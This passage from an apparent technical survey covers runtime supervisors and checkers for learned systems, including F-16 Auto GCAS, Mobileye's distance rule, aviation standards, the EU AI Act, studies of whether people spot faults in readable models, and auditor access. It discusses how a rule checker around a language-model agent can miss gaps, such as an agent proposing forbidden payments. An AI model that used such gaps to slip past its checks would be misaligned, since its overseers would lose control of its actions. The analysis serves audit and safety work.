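| Car (Bansal and colleagues) | It detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance | One step of the geometric check | The laser scanner works | One formula per scanner |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | No action that breaks a rule takes effect | Checker | Every relevant action passes through it, and its recorded facts are true | Any language model |
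| Satellite (Henzinger and colleagues) | A warning comes before the certificate fails | Run-time monitor | Motion model is correct, and each check finishes within 0.1 s | 6 state variables |
| ACAS Xu (Katz and colleagues) | The advice is correct in specified situations | The networks themselves | Inputs lie in the specified ranges | 45 networks of 300 units |

The proofs in the first five rows assume nothing about any network, so engineers can replace the rover's network with one a thousand times as large without redoing the proof. But they would have to check an ACAS Xu network again after any change to its weights.

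Other evidence for these systems comes mostly from simulations, which often use the same model as the proof. The 10,000 simulated runs of the rover can reveal programming errors and how often the monitor intervenes, but not wheel slip that the simulation leaves out. The recorded Waymo scenes are better evidence for the car's geometric check because they come from real roads, although a recording can't show how the car would have braked. Nesti and colleagues tested their physical pendulum and rover, but the pendulum's monitor omits a step that the safety proof requires. None of these examples combines a complete proof with a long record of ordinary use that shows how often the proof's assumptions held.

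Industrial practice may be far from a proof of this kind. For example, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the company MSBAI, where they work, builds for engineering, space operations and other high-risk work. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a physics program makes the final decision. The paper calls this program "validated", which normally means that its results agree with measurements or trusted calculations. Such agreement is useful evidence, but it is not a proof that covers every case.

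The company's measurements mainly concern how well the software works. For example, in a test of 100 cases with one attempt each, it increased the share of airflow simulations on unfamiliar aircraft shapes that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%. That makes the software substantially more useful, but it doesn't measure how often the rules engine would miss a dangerous action. Grosvenor and colleagues don't present their applications as equally mature demonstrations for certification, and several of the nuclear reactor control mechanisms are still research targets.

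## Do people find the faults in models they can read?

A solver can prove that a model meets a specification, but a person still has to notice when the specification is wrong or the model has learned something absurd. The case for readable supervisors assumes that people who can read a model will spot such faults. Most experiments that test this assumption use simple predictors, and their results are discouraging. In practice, though, reading a model has sometimes exposed a dangerous fault.

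### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices using a linear regression. The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, but the model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model.

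The two-feature model adds $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw these numbers were much better at predicting the model's output than the other three groups with a model, by about 0.9 standard deviations judging by the reported test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-feature version whose workings were hidden, even though following it would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments.

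One apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model err. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations.

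Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In a later experiment with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the error when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who saw one. The difference was also not significant in another experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. The harm is therefore avoidable, but visible coefficients did not make people significantly better at correcting the model's large mistakes in any of the four experiments.

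The participants were laypeople whose job was to price apartments, not to look for faults in a model. An auditor's work is closer to that of the researchers, who looked for a fault and found one by reading the model's coefficients. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment for that reason.

### What slows a reader down

People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. But the effect of size depends on the task. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants used explanations to judge which of two models was more accurate, and the number of features made no detectable difference.

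Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which features of a rule set cost readers time. They recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. The rules, up to ten lines long, described the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. These are the average effects on the time people took to answer a question correctly:

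| Change to the rule set | Extra time (s) |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. For example, a medical rule set might define "frail" as "over 80 and underweight" and then use "frail" in its other rules. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time, although programmers usually name such combinations.

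Longer rule sets didn't make people significantly less accurate, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether changing one fact would change the verdict than to predict a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were about 80% lower. Auditors ask the harder type of question when they check whether a decision depends on an applicant's sex.

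In practice, rule sets can be far longer than ten lines. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) calculates that an ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, amounts to 32,000 rules. At one minute per rule, an auditor would need 533 hours to read them once. Shorter rule sets can also be hard to follow. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* describes fitted models in which several rules apply to the same case and push the prediction in opposite directions.

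### Data scientists who explained the faults away

Professionals also miss faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had a readable additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart can show each input's whole effect. The other five had a black box with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

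The test contained six common problems, and on average participants noticed fewer than three. For one problem, the researchers set the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. They asked all 11 participants directly about age and income and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but only four earned it. One person with the readable model saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

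A survey of 197 data scientists had similar results. People with the readable model answered questions about its charts more accurately than people with SHAP, but few in either group voiced suspicions, and only 18% of all participants gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy. Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the labels for about half of the participants so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, yet they rated it no less ready for deployment. Users of the readable model were, however, more sceptical of the nonsensical charts than SHAP users were.

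### How the asthma rule came to light

The best-known example of people finding such a fault is the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had treated them aggressively. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule learner trained on the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

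Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that nobody needed medical training to question this rule. At the next meeting, the team asked the project's doctors, who attributed the pattern to the aggressive treatment and also thought that patients with asthma seek help sooner. The team then decided not to use the neural network, because it had almost certainly learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

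The fault was easy to see because it took up one short line and contradicted common sense. But the team also needed doctors to explain the pattern, and had to know how hospitals would use the predictions. An insurer that only wants to forecast deaths could use the same rule without a problem. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't have exposed the danger, because the test patients had received the same special care. As Caruana (2022) points out, a model scores better on such a test if it has learned the pattern.

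The readers in the 1990s still missed similar faults, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, and a person could scroll through a list of its 56 terms, most of which were curves for single inputs. In these curves, chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. Another curve looked strange because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, which led the team to discover that the records listed normal rates as zero.

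Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions had 4,456 terms, and in their paper they examined only the six most important for each of three patients. At five minutes per term, an expert could review their pneumonia model in under five hours but would need more than nine working weeks for the readmission model. The team suggests sorting the terms by importance, which saves time, but a dangerous pattern that affects few patients could end up near the bottom of the list.

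This case shows that reading can expose a fault that testing would miss, but not how often that happens, because nobody knows how many faults the readers overlooked. The same is true of the cruise-control bug that Ashok and colleagues noticed in a small decision tree.

### Rules for controllers and agents

Unlike a price model, which makes one prediction at a time, a supervisor's rules have to keep a machine safe over a whole sequence of actions. The closest experiment to checking such rules is in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), where 62 people checked rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which resembles the notation for shields but can also refer to measured quantities and time limits. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game, whether some such plans could lose, or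 whether no plan could obey the rules at all.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid sets, but when a rule set allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and the effect was large (d = −1.12, where d is a difference in standard deviations). They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

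Each participant got questions that used formulas, plain English or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28) but tended to be overconfident. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than its authors. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studies how people trained in temporal logic misread it, and warns that software will enforce a misunderstood rule without any safeguard.

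The faults in this experiment were also harder to spot than the asthma rule. That rule was visible and looked wrong, whereas an unsafe rule set may contain only sensible rules but lack one it needs. For example, an office agent's rules might forbid it to email secret files to outside addresses but not forbid it to post them on a public web page. An auditor can read and agree with every rule and still miss the gap.

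The 45% figure doesn't estimate how professional auditors would do, because most participants knew little about formal methods and none had a solver. But their task was easier in one respect, since their opponents never moved, while a real car has to deal with traffic. The tendency to approve is the more worrying result, because an audit is meant to catch unsafe cases.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 do little to show whether people find the faults in models they can read. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people read a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man and worked out its next move. The study measured their accuracy, speed and trust, but not whether they could find a fault. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) had ten clinicians rate explanations of a heart-disease model, which measures their preferences rather than their ability to find faults. *Interpretable reinforcement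 learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of endpoints as a stand-in for readability and says that controlled user studies are still necessary. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* gives cost as a reason to use such substitutes. There seems to be no published experiment in which professional auditors or engineers search a supervisor of realistic size for planted faults.

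### Reading as part of an audit

None of these experiments supports a universal size limit, such as 20 rules. People could manage ten lines when predicting an output, but eight coefficients hindered people in another task. An auditor can set a limit based on the question and the time available. A useful report of a model's size would include the total number of rules, the number of defined concepts, and how many rules can apply to one case.

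Auditors are likely to find more faults if they write down what they expect before they look at the model. For the pneumonia model, doctors could mark each of the 46 inputs as likely to raise the risk, lower it or make no difference. Comparing their answers with the curves would single out asthma, chest pain and lung disease, even if nobody reading the curves alone would have noticed them. The experiment in which people estimated prices first gives this idea some support, though nobody has tested it on audits.

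Narrow questions also help people find faults. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) searches published decision trees only for inputs that the law regulates. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), one participant looked for what triggered a fault in a simulated driver by requesting videos of specific manoeuvres. After ruling out other options, the participant noticed that the car always moved from lane 4 to lane 1. The driver was a learned agent, so this kind of search doesn't require a readable model.

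Software should do the checks that people do badly. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that well-known toolkits produce rule models with defects such as overlapping rules that conflict, which a program can search for. For rules like those in the capture-the-flag experiment, a solver can look for a plan that obeys every rule and still loses, as Z3 did for toy Pong. The auditor then judges one plan instead of imagining all possible plans. But the solver needs a definition of losing, so it can't find a harm that nobody has specified.

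Auditors can also trust AI assistants too much. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), AI assistants helped 71 auditors find more successful attacks on generative AI, but the auditors often accepted the assistants' assessments with little change. Auditors could guard against this by recording their own judgement before seeing the assistant's.

An audit firm can also estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by planting some. If the reviewers find six of ten planted faults and three real ones, they have probably missed about two more real ones, provided the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. Missing rules are probably harder to notice than wrong ones, so some of the planted faults should be deleted rules.

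## Where are such hybrids in service, and what do standards and laws accept?

Most of the supervisors with safety proofs have run only in simulations or laboratories. A related design has flown in US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014, although it supervises human pilots instead of a neural network. Some new cars have a network that drives alongside rule-based software, but their makers publish little about how the two share control.

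### An aircraft that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's description of the system, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works in three steps:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance.
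2. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

The system waits until the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

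Auto GCAS resembles Simplex, but it intervenes only when it can establish that doing so will help. A cautious Simplex monitor instead switches to the fallback controller whenever it can't show that the network's action is safe. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project, introduces an open-source version and ranks the requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then avoid collisions. For example, the system switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's orientation. One reason for this ranking is that pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them.

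Because of this ranking, the system cannot guarantee that the aircraft never hits the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes. The laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The manufacturer's more recent count, in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Taiwan is adding the system to its F-16V fleet and expects to finish before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

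Outsiders can check part of this record. The Air Force declassified the cockpit video of the 2016 rescue, which is strong evidence that the system worked in that case. The rescue totals come from the manufacturer and the laboratory, and counting a rescue means judging that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. There seems to be no public figure for how often per flight hour the system pulls up unnecessarily or fails to pull up when it should.

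The record is also weak evidence of how well the system would supervise a network. A trained pilot rarely needs rescuing, but a poor network might need it many times a day, and in situations that no pilot would create.

### Blending commands in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a less abrupt supervisor on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. Its command is a weighted average:

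command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The supervisor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It calculates the smallest margin to any limit along that path and checks that the path ends in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, reaching 1 at the limit, where only the backup acts. The model car described earlier also blended two commands, but its fallback controller's weight did not have to reach 1 at the safety limit.

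The team flew 14 scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and where the aircraft could fly. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the supervisor enforced them every time. These flights are better evidence than a simulation, but there were only five, and the pilot was again human. The supervisor is not in regular service.

### Networks beside classical software in cars

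The chip company NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the core driving, turning sensor data into decisions without hand-written steps in between. A second set of programs, which NVIDIA calls a classical safety stack, runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails. According to Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, the new S-Class will have the same arrangement and is meant to support future robotaxis.

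NVIDIA says the architecture helps carmakers deliver systems that are predictable and verifiable. To verify one, an outsider would need to know at least when the classical stack overrules the network, how often it intervenes, and which sensors and networks it relies on. If both stacks use the same neural network to find pedestrians, for instance, both may miss the same ones. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published any of this information for the CLA.

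The CLA won a top award from Euro NCAP, a European organisation that crash-tests cars and tests whether they avoid collisions. The award provides some independent evidence about the whole car. It doesn't show that the classical stack would catch the network's mistakes, because a car that brakes in time on the test track passes whichever stack made it brake.

### Mobileye's distance rules

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has published its rules. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A learned or conventional planner can choose how to drive, but the rules limit its choices. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a car in front:

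d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of the car in front. During the response time ρ, the car behind may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m. If the car in front is stationary and ρ is 0.1 s, the formula gives 42.81 m, the same threshold as in the Simplex example. Mobileye's rule is the same calculation as the Simplex rule, except that it also covers a moving obstacle.

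Anyone can check this formula, but how well it prevents collisions depends on the values assumed. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the minimum distance rises to 34.35 m, so a car that follows at 29.35 m may hit it. A larger margin would make the car slower in traffic and lead other drivers to cut in. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for such models, lists the kinds of assumption that developers should consider but does not set their values. An auditor therefore needs both the formula and the values used in the car as sold.

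The model is also meant to guarantee only that the car never causes a crash, provided it perceives its surroundings correctly. Another driver can still hit it, and the proof that nobody crashes requires every road user to follow the rules. A passenger may want a stronger guarantee, and a regulator may want evidence that the car's perception is correct, which the formula assumes.

### What a verified monitor changes in aviation

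Aviation authorities normally require evidence that developers built safety-critical software to strict standards, which is difficult to produce for a neural network. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, treats run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. Run-time assurance means checking and correcting a system during operation. The standard's examples include ground-collision avoidance and an autopilot based on machine learning. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 edition is still current.

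The design is close to Simplex, with a monitor, a switch and a fallback controller (called a "recovery function" in the standard). It adds a component that checks incoming data before the others use it.

The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must supply the evidence that the network lacks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that all three must reach the assurance level the network would otherwise have needed, which is the highest level if the network's failure could be catastrophic. For every condition in which the network may operate, the developer must also have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid the network to operate in those conditions.

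A verified monitor can therefore reduce the evidence required for the network, sometimes greatly. Developers can use commercial software without its source code, and ASTM expects that they can update the network after certification with few changes to the approval. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that developers can also get partial credit for assurance work already done on the network.

But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. They put the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation at one in a billion flight hours. Suppose the monitor and recovery function together fail once in every million times they are needed. If the network needs them once in 1,000 hours, the system fails about once in a billion hours, which meets the threshold. If it needs them every hour, the system fails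 about once in a million hours, which is a thousand times too often. The Simplex proof avoids this problem only by assuming that the monitor and the fallback controller always work.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence about the network, including its training data, its performance on new cases and how far people can explain its output. An applicant can compensate for gaps in the evidence about learning and explanation by adding a layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, but this cannot make up for a missing safety assessment.

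The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint process standard for AI in aircraft. Grosvenor and colleagues described it as still in development in 2026, so developers can't yet show compliance with it. They argue that such documents increasingly agree on placing an independent check around a learned component, but acknowledge that this doesn't amount to a single certification regime.

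### A test of the approach in small aircraft

Small civil aircraft need a different version of Auto GCAS because they can't climb as steeply as fighters. They may have to turn left or right while climbing, so the monitor must choose between at least three manoeuvres. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to certify such a system. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the report but hasn't adopted it as policy.

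They tested software whose design draws on F3269, together with a commercial autopilot, in 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. The software avoided hitting the ground when the team recreated real accidents, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in it. Even a perfect record in these flights would show only that failures occur less than about once in 20 hours, by the rule of thumb used earlier for obstacle detectors. Flight tests of this length can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires, so most of the evidence has to come from the design.

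One such argument is that an independent autopilot commands only normal manoeuvres, whatever the supervisor, Auto GCAS, requests, so a single fault in Auto GCAS can't force the controls to their limits. LeClair and colleagues accept that the fault could still become catastrophic if the pilot gets no warning or responds too late. They would therefore permit a small risk that the system causes a crash, provided it prevents many more crashes than it causes. Regulators already apply this reasoning to systems that prevent collisions between aircraft.

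### What AI law requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties most relevant to a hybrid are:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What a readable supervisor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Automatic records of events throughout the system's life, kept for at least six months | The rule, threshold and inputs behind each decision |
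| Documentation | The system's general logic, design choices and how its components fit together | The exact rules in force |
| Human oversight | People who can interpret the output, override it and stop the system | A stated reason for each intervention |

The Act doesn't explicitly reduce a company's duties for what the last column shows. A bank whose rules decide 90% of loan applications has the same duties as one that sends every application to a network. The rules also can't replace human oversight, because the Act requires a person who can intervene. But they may make the duties easier to meet. An applicant can ask for the main elements of certain decisions, and the bank can cite the rule if a rule refused the loan, but it has to find another explanation if the network did.

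A program that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. This exception doesn't cover a hybrid, because a hybrid still contains a neural network. It also wouldn't normally cover a decision tree that an algorithm learned from data, however short the tree is.

The Act's logging duty leaves most of the detail to the developer. It doesn't require logs of the state and proposed action in every control period, which an auditor needs to find interventions that a Simplex monitor missed. It also doesn't specify what evidence to log for each predicate that a language-model agent's checker evaluates. Two companies could therefore both keep logs for six months, but an auditor might be able to reconstruct a decision from only one company's logs.

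For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses compliance itself, rather than an independent auditor. The Act excludes military systems such as the F-16's, and leaves most requirements for AI in cars and civil aircraft to the laws for those vehicles.

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The requirement applies to the developer, so adding a rule-based checker to one of its products doesn't exempt it. The checker's rules and records could still be useful evidence for the auditor.

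### What auditors need access to

A legal right to audit achieves little if the auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this access can produce misleading results and does little to help auditors find the cause of a failure. They also point out that it prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately.

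That last objection is especially important for hybrids. Suppose an auditor asks an office agent to make 1,000 suspicious payments, and none goes through. The language model may have refused all of them, or it may have proposed all of them and the checker blocked each one. The outputs could look the same, but in the second case only the checker protects the company's money, and a single missing rule could let a payment through.

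Casper and colleagues call for two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine a model's weights and internal activations, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain a copy to reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't. With "outside-the-box" access, they can read the code, documentation, training data and results of internal tests. Auditors could do some of this work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection, so the company wouldn't have to hand over its model.

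A readable supervisor gives an auditor something like white-box access to one component, without requiring them to interpret millions of weights. In the payment example, the auditor could read the rules, look for payments that no rule covers and test those first. They could also use records of blocked calls to count how often the model proposed a forbidden payment. But they would still need access to the model to find out why it proposed those payments, or to judge the many actions that the rules permit.
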